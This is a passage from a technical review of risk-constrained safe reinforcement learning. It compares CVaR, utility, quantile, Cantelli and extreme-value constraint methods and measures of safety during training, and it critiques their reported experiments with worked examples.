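The variance of G is E[G²] − E[G]². WCSAC assumes that G follows a normal distribution, so its CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 0.05, or 2.42 at ε = 0.02. If the critic predicts a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 12, the CVaR at ε = 0.05 is about 40.

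This estimate varies much less than one based on 0.6 tail episodes, but its accuracy depends on the normal assumption, which Tangri and Calliess found to underestimate the tail in their tests. WCSAC also limits the CVaR of future cost only, so it ignores unsafe steps earlier in the episode.

A distributional critic learns a set of quantiles of the cost, so it doesn't need to assume that costs are normally distributed. The 95 percent quantile, for example, is the cost that 95 percent of outcomes stay below. To learn it, training weights an error by 0.95 if the prediction was too low and by 0.05 if it was too high. The two kinds of error balance when 5 percent of outcomes lie above the prediction. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, CVaR at ε = 0.05 is the average of the five highest.

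*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the trust region of CPO with a quantile critic, which it uses to estimate CVaR. The method adds the running cost to the state, derives a bound on how much CVaR can change between two policies, and uses the Lagrangian approach to find each update.

Quantiles don't remove the shortage of data, because at ε = 0.02 only the top two of 100 quantiles describe the tail, and they still depend on rare events. Tangri and Calliess also criticise these methods for their extra complexity and for basing the constraint's gradient on a small fraction of episodes. A replay buffer provides more examples, but most of them come from older policies. A buffer of a million steps holds 1,000 episodes, of which about 20 are in the tail at ε = 0.02.

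### PPO as a black box

Lee and colleagues avoid the shortage of samples by defining the tail over steps instead of episodes, so even a short batch has thousands. Their framework covers a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents. Each is the minimum over η of η + E[g(X − η)], where X is a cost and the function g sets how strongly to weigh high costs. Choosing g(x) = x gives the mean, and g(x) = x⁺/ε gives CVaR.

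For a measured quantity v, such as speed, with a limit v_max, they replace the reward at each step with

> r − λ(η + (v − η)⁺/ε − v_max)

The new reward depends only on the current step, so the agent doesn't need a running total. For example, with ε = 0.3, η = 3.1 and v_max = 3.21, a step at speed 3.4 lowers the reward by 0.89λ, while a step at 3.0 raises it by 0.11λ. PPO can maximise this reward without changes to its code. The program then holds the policy fixed, collects new data, and adjusts λ and η.

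They prove that, for a fixed η, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. The result extends to the best η if this condition also holds in a range around it. They argue that earlier work on limits over whole episodes, including that of Chow and colleagues, did not establish a comparable link between the two problems.

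The experiments used ε = 0.3 and eight episodes for each update of λ and η. Training ran for 5 to 18 million steps, with random noise added to every action because the tasks would otherwise be deterministic. In the velocity tasks, η settled at the speed that the fastest 30 percent of steps exceeded, as the theory predicts. But a limit on the average speed of those steps only loosely constrains episode cost. If HalfCheetah spends 15 percent of its steps at 3.4 metres per second, 15 percent at 3.0 and the rest below that, its fastest 30 percent average 3.2. This meets the limit of 3.2096, even though 150 of every 1,000 steps are unsafe.

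In the navigation tasks, v was the usual 0-or-1 cost and the limit was zero. The results for the Point robot at level 1 are averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | PPO: cost | PPO: return | Lee and colleagues: cost | Lee and colleagues: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

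Zero cost is a good result, but it isn't evidence that limiting CVaR works better than limiting the mean. When costs can't be negative, CVaR is zero exactly when the mean is zero, so a limit of zero on either is the same constraint. With η = 0, its starting value in these tasks, the penalty is an ordinary Lagrangian penalty multiplied by 1/0.3. The proof also doesn't cover these tests, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

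Lee and colleagues call their method the only PPO-based one with strictly zero violations, citing the results of Ji and colleagues. The baselines in those results only had to stay within a limit of 25, so the right comparison would have been PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero. Lee and colleagues also started every episode from the same initial state. If this fixed the obstacles as well, the agent could have memorised one safe route. Even with no violations in ten episodes, the true rate of unsafe episodes could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

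### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected cost above a budget b:

> maximise J_r, subject to E[(C − b)⁺] ≤ 0

A limit on E[(C − b)⁺] restricts the average excess of the episode cost C over b, counting episodes at or below b as zero. This is a utility constraint, meaning that it limits the average of a chosen function of the episode cost. It also limits CVaR, because setting η = b in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula shows that CVaR is at most b + E[(C − b)⁺]/ε for every tail share ε. The designer doesn't have to choose a tail share, and the program doesn't have to estimate VaR.

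Utility-constrained policies (UCP) builds on SAC and has a critic with 100 cost quantiles. The policy's inputs include a running total that starts at −b, where b is the budget, and rises with each unsafe step, so it is positive once the robot has exceeded its budget. Each training episode uses a new budget between 0 and 30, and each of 31 budget levels has its own multiplier. A user can therefore change the budget later without retraining.

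The running total is undiscounted. A version that matches the critic's discounting would divide the total by γ at every step, which at γ = 0.99 multiplies an early cost by about 23,000 over 1,000 steps. The discounted version performed much worse in tests, although the paper gives no theoretical justification for the undiscounted total.

With a limit of exactly zero, the multiplier could never fall, as in GUARD. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a tiny average excess. In CarGoal1 with a budget of 0, raising this tolerance from 0 to 10⁻⁶ nearly doubled the return, from 13.3 to 26.2, while the average cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.5. With a budget of 25, the tolerance had little effect.

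They trained five seeds on Safety-Gymnasium and tested each for 1,000 episodes. They also trained versions of their own method with a limit on the mean, or with one fixed budget. The table shows CarGoal1 with a budget of 25:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.8 | 22.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Mean limit, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
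| Mean limit, fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% | 53.6 |
| Mean limit, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Excess limit, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess limit, varied budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |

The last column averages over a different share of episodes in each row, so it is not CVaR. UCP exceeds the budget in 9.4 percent of episodes, by 6.4 on average, which gives an expected excess of 0.60 and a CVaR at ε = 0.05 between 31.4 and 37. The fixed-budget version has a higher number in the last column, but its CVaR is at most about 26 because it rarely exceeds the budget. The versions with a mean limit have a CVaR of at least 46.

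UCP earned more reward than all the baselines in all 16 navigation tasks, by margins ranging from 2 percent in PointCircle2 to twelvefold in PointPush1. Most of this gain comes from standard improvements rather than the new constraint. These are a quantile critic, the reuse of old data and ten-step returns, which add up ten real rewards before relying on the critic's prediction. To separate these improvements from their own contribution, Moghimi and Ávila Pires included a version that keeps them but has a plain mean limit and no running total. In CarGoal1, this version earned two and a half times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian.

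Comparing the two fixed-budget versions isolates the effect of the constraint. In CarGoal1, limiting the excess instead of the mean cut violations from 33 to 0.7 percent of episodes and lowered the return by 18 percent. In the more crowded CarGoal2, the same change cut violations from 46 to 4 percent but lowered the return by 54 percent.

A stricter limit on the mean might achieve something similar. In PointGoal1, the version with a mean limit and varied budgets had a return of 25.4 and an average cost of 12.6 when its budget was 5. UCP with a budget of 25 had the same return and an average cost of 12.0. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report the tail only for budgets of 25, so their results don't show which of these two policies has fewer high-cost episodes. Any method that limits the tail should have to outperform a stricter mean limit, which is an easy baseline to run.

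On the Ant velocity task, with a budget of 25, UCP exceeded the budget in 40 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent for the plain mean limit. However, the episodes above the budget had an average cost of 28, compared with 42 under the mean limit. In the velocity tasks, the agents tended to run at unsafe speeds early in the episode until they had used up the budget, then slow down. Limiting the excess controls how many unsafe steps they take, but gives them no reason to take fewer than the budget allows.

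## Training with a limit on value-at-risk or violation probability

If all violations are about equally bad, a designer can limit how often they happen:

> maximise J_r, subject to P(C > d) ≤ ε

Requiring that the probability of cost exceeding d be at most ε is equivalent to keeping value-at-risk (VaR) at tail share ε within d. Training under such a limit is hard because once a policy meets the limit, it rarely produces the episodes it has to learn to avoid.

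### A cost of 1 for each episode over the limit

The most direct method gives each episode a single cost, which is 1 if C exceeds d and 0 otherwise. The average of this cost is the violation probability, so PPO-Lagrangian or CPO can keep it below ε in the usual way. The 1 can be given on the step when the running total of the original cost first exceeds d, but the policy then needs that total as an input.

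The training signal for safety weakens as the policy improves. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the true violation probability is 0.01, so the policy meets the limit. In a batch of 30 episodes, the measured share of violations moves in steps of about 3.3 percentage points, so it can't equal 1 or 2 percent. Its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice the 1-point margin between the true probability and the limit. About 74 percent of batches contain no violation and, as with a CVaR limit, these batches provide no training signal for safety. If the policy improves to one violation in 1,000 episodes, 97 percent of batches contain no violation.

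The signal is also missing when every episode violates the limit. If the limit is 25 and a HalfCheetah policy exceeds its speed threshold on 900 steps per episode, reducing that to 100 steps earns no credit, because the indicator is 1 in both cases.

### Quantiles and remaining allowances

Quantile-constrained RL, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits VaR directly. At ε = 0.05, the 95 percent quantile of episode cost must be at most d. This is the same requirement as before, but the quantile has the same unit as the cost, so it reflects progress that the indicator does not. With a limit of 25, for example, the quantile can fall from 400 to 100 while the violation probability stays the same.

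Gao and colleagues describe the method's policy gradient as approximate. The exact gradient of a quantile depends on the density of episode costs at that quantile, and few episodes have costs near it. The estimate of the quantile is also noisy, with a standard error of √(ε(1 − ε)/N)/f for a large number of episodes N, where f is that density. If costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the 98 percent quantile is 39 and f is 0.002, so an estimate from 30 episodes has a standard error of about 13.

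Sauté RL, also from 2022, is designed to prevent all violations. It includes the remaining allowance (d minus the cost so far) in the state. Like the running total in CVaR methods, this lets the robot learn to be more cautious as its allowance runs out. A follow-up method, Simmer, also changes the allowance on a schedule during training.

A robot that receives its allowance as an input can still exceed it. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with a limit of 25. In the last fifth of training on PointGoal1, only 56 percent of Sauté's episodes and 86 percent of Simmer's met the limit. In two Circle tasks, where the boundaries never move, Sauté met it in over 99 percent of episodes.

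### Canary's bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid counting rare violations. Their method, Canary, keeps the limit many standard deviations above the average cost. Let μ be the mean episode cost and σ its standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any k > 0:

> P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

Setting k = d − μ gives an upper bound on the violation probability. Requiring that bound to be at most ε, and rearranging, gives the Cantelli constraint:

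> (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d

The condition μ ≤ d is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without this condition, a policy whose cost is reliably far above d would satisfy the constraint.

For d = 100, μ = 40 and ε = 0.02, the constraint is 49σ² ≤ 3,600, so σ can be at most 8.6. If costs followed a normal distribution, the 98 percent quantile would be 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and σ could be as high as 29. The gap widens as the limit gets stricter:

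| ε | Standard deviations from μ to d: Cantelli | Normal | Largest σ for d = 100, μ = 40: Cantelli | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.28 | 20 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 1.64 | 14 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 2.05 | 8.6 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.33 | 6.0 | 26 |

No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter without further assumptions about the distribution. For example, a policy with a cost of 38.8 in 98 percent of episodes and 100 in the other 2 percent has a mean cost of 40 and a standard deviation of 8.6. Its high-cost episodes are exactly at the limit, so any wider spread could push them over it. Most real distributions are less extreme, so Canary is usually safer than the designer asked.

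Canary is also stricter than a CVaR limit. Any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets a CVaR limit with the same ε and d, and therefore the VaR limit, but the reverse isn't true, so Canary may reject a policy that satisfies the original requirement and earns more reward.

### The augmented cost and the three-tier update

Canary builds on CPO, which predicts from step-by-step advantages how a change to the policy will affect the cost. The mean cost is a sum over steps, but the variance isn't. Tangri and Calliess use σ² = E[C²] − μ² and write C² as a sum of a second, augmented cost. If y is the total cost before the current step, c is the cost of that step and there is no discounting, the augmented cost is

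> c² + 2yc

When each step's cost is 0 or 1, the first unsafe step of an episode has an augmented cost of 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the hundredth 199. The total after n unsafe steps is n². Canary adds y to the state and trains a third critic to predict the augmented cost, alongside the critics for reward and ordinary cost.

The squared mean, μ², can't be split into step costs this way because it depends on many episodes together. Canary squares CPO's prediction of the new mean.

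Each update then follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean cost of d or less, lower the mean as much as possible and ignore reward.
2. If the mean can meet the limit but the Cantelli constraint can't also hold, reduce the violation of the Cantelli constraint as much as possible while keeping the predicted mean within d.
3. If both constraints can hold, maximise the predicted return subject to both.

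Reducing variance has an odd side effect. The gradient of the Cantelli constraint weights each episode by

> (1/ε − 1)C² + 2(d − μ/ε)C

and the update makes episodes with low weights more likely. With d = 100, μ = 40 and ε = 0.02, the weight is 0 for an episode without any cost and about −74,000 for one that costs 38.8, which is the minimum. While the constraint is driving the update, Canary therefore prefers a moderately costly episode to a perfectly safe one, because a cost of 0 widens the spread.

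Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot the constraint. Like CPO's bound, it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for costs. They used γ = 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound infinite, so the evidence that Canary is safe during training comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

### How noisy each constraint is

The main theoretical argument for Canary concerns noise, measured by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Tangri and Calliess derived how relative variance scales for each constraint's value and gradient. Here p is the violation probability, f is the share of episodes with any cost, and N is the number of episodes. The last column uses p = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and f = 0.9.

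| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance proportional to | Contributing episodes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those that cost more than d | 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | Those that cost more than VaR | 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost | 1/(fN) | 900 |

As the requirement becomes stricter, p and ε shrink, but f does not have to. The advantage disappears when costs are rare. If only 1 percent of episodes have any cost and ε is 0.02, the CVaR and Cantelli estimates depend on the same 1 percent. Canary is therefore better suited to energy use or time near obstacles than to rare collisions.

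These rates assume that costs are never negative, that VaR is above zero, and that a negligible share of episodes costs exactly VaR. They also assume that costs among the episodes that contribute don't become more erratic as ε shrinks, and that the mean and squared-cost terms in the Cantelli constraint don't nearly cancel. Finally, the margin by which a policy meets or misses a constraint must stay in proportion to the part estimated from samples. For the indicator, this means the policy always uses the same fraction of its allowed violation probability. The main result covers idealised estimates without a critic, but Tangri and Calliess show, under one more assumption, that the noise in the estimates Canary uses is at most of the same order of magnitude. In their simplest test environment, the noise of the indicator and CVaR constraints grew as ε fell, while that of the Cantelli constraint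 stayed flat.

Despite these rates, a small batch can be too small to measure the variance. For example, the earlier policy has a cost of 30 in 98 percent of episodes and 90 in the rest. Its true standard deviation is 8.4, twice what the Cantelli constraint allows if we now set d = 60 and ε = 0.02. But 55 percent of 30-episode batches contain no episode with a cost of 90, so their measured variance is zero and the policy appears to pass easily. Canary learns from ordinary variation between episodes, which helps only if that variation gives some indication of the rare high-cost episodes.

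### Canary's experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three environments that they rewrote to run on a GPU. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy its motors use. PointGoal is a version of PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 100 instead of the usual 25. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The allowed violation probability was 2 percent in all three environments.

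Each method was trained with 30 seeds, for 10 million steps in EcoAnt, 2 million in PointGoal and 1 million in IcyLake. The baselines were PPO, CPO with the indicator constraint, CVaR-PPO and CVaR-constrained CPO. The table shows averages over the second half of training. A seed counts as safe if its average violation probability was at most 2 percent.

| Environment | Method | Violation probability | Safe seeds | Return |
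|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-PPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-constrained CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-PPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
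| PointGoal | CVaR-constrained CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO, indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-PPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-constrained CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

They conclude that Canary is the only method that reliably meets the VaR limit in every environment. The results support this if "reliably" means in at least 26 of 30 seeds. Canary's advantage is clear in IcyLake and in EcoAnt, where almost every constrained run of the other methods failed. But in PointGoal, CVaR-constrained CPO was safe in as many seeds as Canary, and its average return was 2.4 higher. That difference could be chance, because the standard errors are 2.0 for CVaR-constrained CPO and 0.6 for Canary.

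Canary earned only 6 percent of PPO's return in both robot tasks, although PPO is an unfair standard because it violated the limit in more than half of its episodes. The comparison is better in IcyLake, where CVaR-constrained CPO earned 0.93 with an average violation probability of 2.0 percent. Policies close to the limit can therefore earn much more than Canary's 0.67. Canary's few failures in IcyLake also seem to have been serious. Its violation probability has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points over 30 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 points between seeds.

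In EcoAnt, indicator-based CPO exceeded the 2 percent limit by only one percentage point and earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary. Training CPO with a 1 percent limit might have brought it under 2 percent while keeping most of that advantage. The experiments didn't include this baseline, which would be fair because Canary's violation probability was a tenth of the limit.

CVaR-PPO's poor results are unlikely to come from careless tuning. It was the only method that Tangri and Calliess tuned by search, and they tried 12 combinations of settings in each environment, and more in the two robot tasks. In IcyLake, all 12 gave a violation probability between 32 and 37 percent. In EcoAnt, stronger penalties lowered the violation probability to about twice the limit, but even stronger ones made training unstable.

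In the two robot tasks, every seed still violated the Cantelli constraint on average in the second half of training. Meeting the constraint at ε = 0.02 requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the median distance was only 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violation probabilities are below about 2.6 and 3.8 percent. The measured rates were lower because the actual distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows.

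A normal distribution errs far more in the other direction, understating the risk in these two tasks by up to six orders of magnitude.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao and colleagues model the tail instead of bounding it. Their method, Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO), collects the episodes that cost more than the average and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The fitted distribution has a scale s and a shape ξ, which controls how heavy the tail is. If u is the share of episodes above the average, the constraint is

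> μ + (s/ξ)·((u/ε)^ξ − 1) ≤ d

The second term is a safety margin, the estimated distance from the average cost to the VaR at tail share ε. Suppose 40 percent of episodes cost more than the average, s = 6, ξ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. The margin is then 30 × (8^0.2 − 1) = 15.5, so with a limit of 25, the average cost can be at most 9.5.

EVO solves this with CPO's update, using the margin fitted to recent episodes, which amounts to setting a stricter limit on the mean. The obvious baseline is therefore again CPO with a fixed, stricter limit. In a related test, Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted quantile with a constant one. This version also met the cost limit but earned less reward. Testing several constants would show more clearly how much the tail model adds.

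The method has two statistical weaknesses. The generalised Pareto distribution describes excesses above a high threshold, but the average cost isn't a high threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones. To get more data, they reuse older episodes and multiply each old cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This can correct the average cost, but it distorts the tail of the cost distribution. If the ratio is 0.5, for example, an episode with a cost of 40 is counted as having a cost of 20, although the robot would still take 40 unsafe steps if it repeated that behaviour.

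Gao and colleagues prove that EVO's estimate of the tail quantile has a lower variance than a direct estimate from the same number of samples. But EVO can only use episodes above the average as samples. If half of all episodes are above the average and the target is the 95 percent quantile, their formulas give EVO 47 percent of the direct method's variance for equal sample numbers. The direct method can use all the episodes, so it has twice as many samples, and EVO's variance is then 95 percent of the direct method's. In their experiments, however, reusing old episodes reduced the variance of the fit.

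EVO was trained for 10 million steps with six seeds on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The paper reports that EVO quickly reached the limit and then had zero violations, with returns comparable to CPO's and better than those of Sauté and WCSAC, which assumes normally distributed costs. WCSAC clearly exceeded the limit in CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah. "Zero violations" means that the average cost stayed within the limit, though individual episodes could still exceed it. The proof also covers the average, which it shows stays within the limit if the margin is larger than CPO's worst-case error.

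Gao and colleagues also scored each method by dividing its average return by the sum of its share of violating episodes and a small constant. For each task, they scaled the scores of EVO and the four main baselines to add up to 1. EVO scored highest in seven of the eight tasks. It beat the runner-up by 0.275 to 0.192 in PointGoal1, but only by 0.250 to 0.245 in the Ant velocity task. The ratio depends heavily on the constant when violations are rare, so these scores are weak evidence for small differences.

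### SteinGate

Chemingui and colleagues argue that EVO is too cautious and that fitting a tail distribution to a few rare episodes is unreliable while the policy keeps changing. Their method, SteinGate, compares the costs of all recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the costs fit the reference well enough, SteinGate makes the next policy update to increase reward. Otherwise, it makes the update only to reduce cost.

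SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the cost limit d and caps the result at 1, so every violation becomes exactly 1. The reference distribution combines a share of episodes with no cost, a small share of violations, and a smooth curve for the costs in between. The default curve is a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 2/7. With a limit of 25, episodes that have some cost but stay within the limit would average a cost of about 7.

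SteinGate measures how well the middle part fits with Stein's method. If costs x follow a smooth density q(x), then for any suitable test function g,

> E[g(x)·(log q)′(x) + g′(x)] = 0

For Beta(2, 5) and g(x) = x(1 − x), the expression inside the brackets is 2 − 7x, which averages zero only if the mean of x is 2/7. A batch with a mean cost of 0.4 gives an average of −0.8, which is a clear mismatch. The kernelised Stein discrepancy combines many such test functions, so it also detects differences in shape. It can be computed from only the observed costs and the formula for the reference, without a model of the policy's cost distribution.

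The total discrepancy is the sum of any shortfall in cost-free episodes, any excess of violations, and the Stein discrepancy multiplied by the share of episodes in the middle. SteinGate multiplies this total by a weight, adds the reference's own risk and compares the result with a risk budget. Suppose the reference has 30 percent cost-free episodes and 1 percent violations, while a batch has 20 percent and 10 percent. The first two terms are then 0.10 and 0.09. The Stein term can increase when costs are much lower than the reference's, as well as when they are higher, so low costs can also block the pursuit of reward. With the test function above, for example, a batch with a mean of 0.1 in the middle part gives +1.3.

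Chemingui and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the risk within budget after each update, with high probability. The required weight is inversely related to the discrepancy, so it becomes very large as the policy approaches the reference. Their bound on the sampling error is also large. With 32 episodes and a weight of 1, it is at least 0.55 at 95 percent confidence, far more than any useful risk budget. Reducing the 0.55 to 0.02 would take about 24,000 episodes. The practical case for SteinGate therefore depends on its experiments.

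They trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds and a limit of 25, using the official EVO code. The table shows the share of episodes within the limit in the last fifth of training, and the average return of episodes that met the limit:

| Method | PointGoal1: within limit | Return | CarGoal1: within limit | Return | PointCircle1: within limit | Return | CarCircle1: within limit | Return |
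|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 25.7% | 22.9 | 77.5% | 47.2 | 57.8% | 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 | 99.0% | 44.3 | 99.5% | 15.6 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.3 | 57.5% | 17.5 | 99.2% | 41.3 | 99.8% | 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.3 | 69.8% | 15.6 | 91.5% | 40.8 | 97.7% | 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 | 99.2% | 46.2 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

The criticism of EVO is convincing for the Goal tasks. SteinGate kept about the same share of episodes within the limit as EVO, and its return was 2.7 times as high in PointGoal1 and 3.9 times as high in CarGoal1. In the Circle tasks, EVO's return was only 4 to 7 percent lower than SteinGate's. Chemingui and colleagues' table shows SteinGate earning higher returns than Sauté and Simmer only in the Circle tasks, although they write that it did so consistently. In the Goal tasks, Sauté and Simmer had higher returns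 per compliant episode than SteinGate but violated the limit much more often.

Gao and colleagues found that EVO earned more reward than Sauté, but Chemingui and colleagues found that Sauté earned almost four times as much as EVO in PointGoal1. Counting only compliant episodes could explain some of the difference, but the settings probably differed too.

With SteinGate, part of the tuning becomes choosing a reference curve. In PointGoal1, a stricter Beta(1, 10) curve gave similar costs but a lower return, while a curve from a different family did about as well as the default. With the limit lowered to 10, the average cost stayed near the limit and sometimes exceeded it. In CarGoal1, SteinGate stayed safe on average with 8, 16 or 32 episodes per update, though results varied more with 8. Because SteinGate caps the cost at the limit, its test ignores how far an episode exceeds the limit, a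 weakness it shares with VaR.

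## Judging safety during learning

A training run can produce a safe policy after taking many unsafe steps. A 10-million-step run at the break-even cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 unsafe steps. If each hazard crossing takes 12 steps, that is more than 20,000 crossings. A run that averages 50 unsafe steps per episode in the first half of training and none in the second has the same total, but a test of its final policy would show no unsafe steps.

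Published results often leave out the early part of training. The violation probabilities for Canary were averages over the second half, and those for SteinGate covered only the last fifth.

### Why PPO keeps meeting hazards

With PPO, the cost critic can learn that driving into a hazard incurs a cost only by training on a batch in which the robot drove into one. After the program discards that batch, only the networks' weights retain what was learned from it.

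The robot can later unlearn how to avoid hazards. Once it drives around them, its batches contain few unsafe steps, so the critic has little data for learning to predict costs near a hazard. The reward still favours shortcuts, and the policy can drift towards them until the robot enters hazards again and the new costs push it back. Ray and colleagues therefore expected such methods to have a minimum rate of unsafe events.

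PPO-Lagrangian adds to the problem because its multiplier lets the average cost rise back to the limit whenever it drops below. With d = 25, the algorithm produces the 250,000 unsafe steps even when it works as intended. With d = 1, a run that meets the limit on average has 10,000 unsafe steps, but the robot still needs some accidents at the start to learn from.

Off-policy methods aren't necessarily safer during training, even though they can learn from the same accident many times. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO with three versions of SAC that stored the last 500,000 steps. Each method trained for 10 million steps with three seeds. In the Hopper velocity task, SAC with a multiplier had a cost rate of 0.72, against 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.12 for CPO. In PointGoal1 the rates were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01, but TRPO-Lagrangian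 and CPO had negative returns, while SAC's return was 25.7. SAC's final policies also exceeded the cost limit of 25, with average costs of 265 in Hopper and 57 in PointGoal1.

### Counting violations during training

Early papers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. Ray and colleagues noted that some papers compared cost curves by eye, preferring methods with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state.

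The table shows three runs, each with ten training episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. All three have a cost rate of 0.025.

| Run | Episode costs | Total cost | Episodes over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 in all ten | 250 | 0% | 0 |
| Two bad episodes | 125 in two, 0 in eight | 250 | 20% | 100 |
| Many small violations | 30 in eight, 10 in one, 0 in one | 250 | 80% | 5 |

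The second run has fewer episodes over the limit than the third, but its largest excess is much higher. As with a finished policy, the right measure depends on whether harm grows with each unsafe step. The largest excess reflects only the worst episode and tends to rise with the length of the run, so it is only comparable between runs of equal length.

"Total violations" can mean either the number of unsafe steps or the number of episodes over the limit. The three runs each have 250 unsafe steps, but they have 0, 2 and 8 episodes over the limit, respectively.

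### The longest unsafe spell

None of these measures shows how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. Here are two episodes of 20 steps, with 1 for an unsafe step:

> A: 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
>
> B: 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0

Both have a total cost of 8. The longest unsafe spell is 8 steps in A and 3 in B, or 0.40 and 0.15 of the episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* builds a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) from these fractions:

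1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in it, divide the longest unsafe spell by the episode's length.
3. For each batch of episodes, keep the highest fraction. A batch that contains A and B scores 0.40.
4. Keep only the worst share ε of batches. The experiments used ε = 0.10.
5. Average their scores.

The argument for EMCC is that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that the agent learns more from brief ones because they show where the safe region ends. The first claim depends on the kind of harm. It is true of an overheating motor, but in a collision most of the damage happens in the first step. If the unsafe steps are collisions, B crashes four times and A crashes once, but B still gets the better EMCC score.

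The paper's own results show both what EMCC adds and how it can mislead. In Circle2D, a small navigation task designed for these tests, an agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden region. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. These are the results for the hardest level:

| Method | EMCC, last third of training | Cost rate | Final average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
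| CPO | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| WCSAC | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAC with a log barrier | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |

SAC with a log barrier, which penalises cost more steeply near the limit, ended with a perfectly safe policy. Yet in its worst batches late in training, the agent violated the constraint for about 28 consecutive steps out of 50, which neither the final cost nor the cost rate shows.

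But TRPO-Lagrangian also gets the best EMCC score, even though its agent drove straight through the forbidden region. Nine unsafe steps in a row are only 0.18 of an episode, so EMCC is low even though the agent exceeds the limit nearly every time. The paper recommends reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, which would show that this policy is unsafe. EMCC is therefore useful as a supplement to total cost, but not for ranking algorithms on its own.

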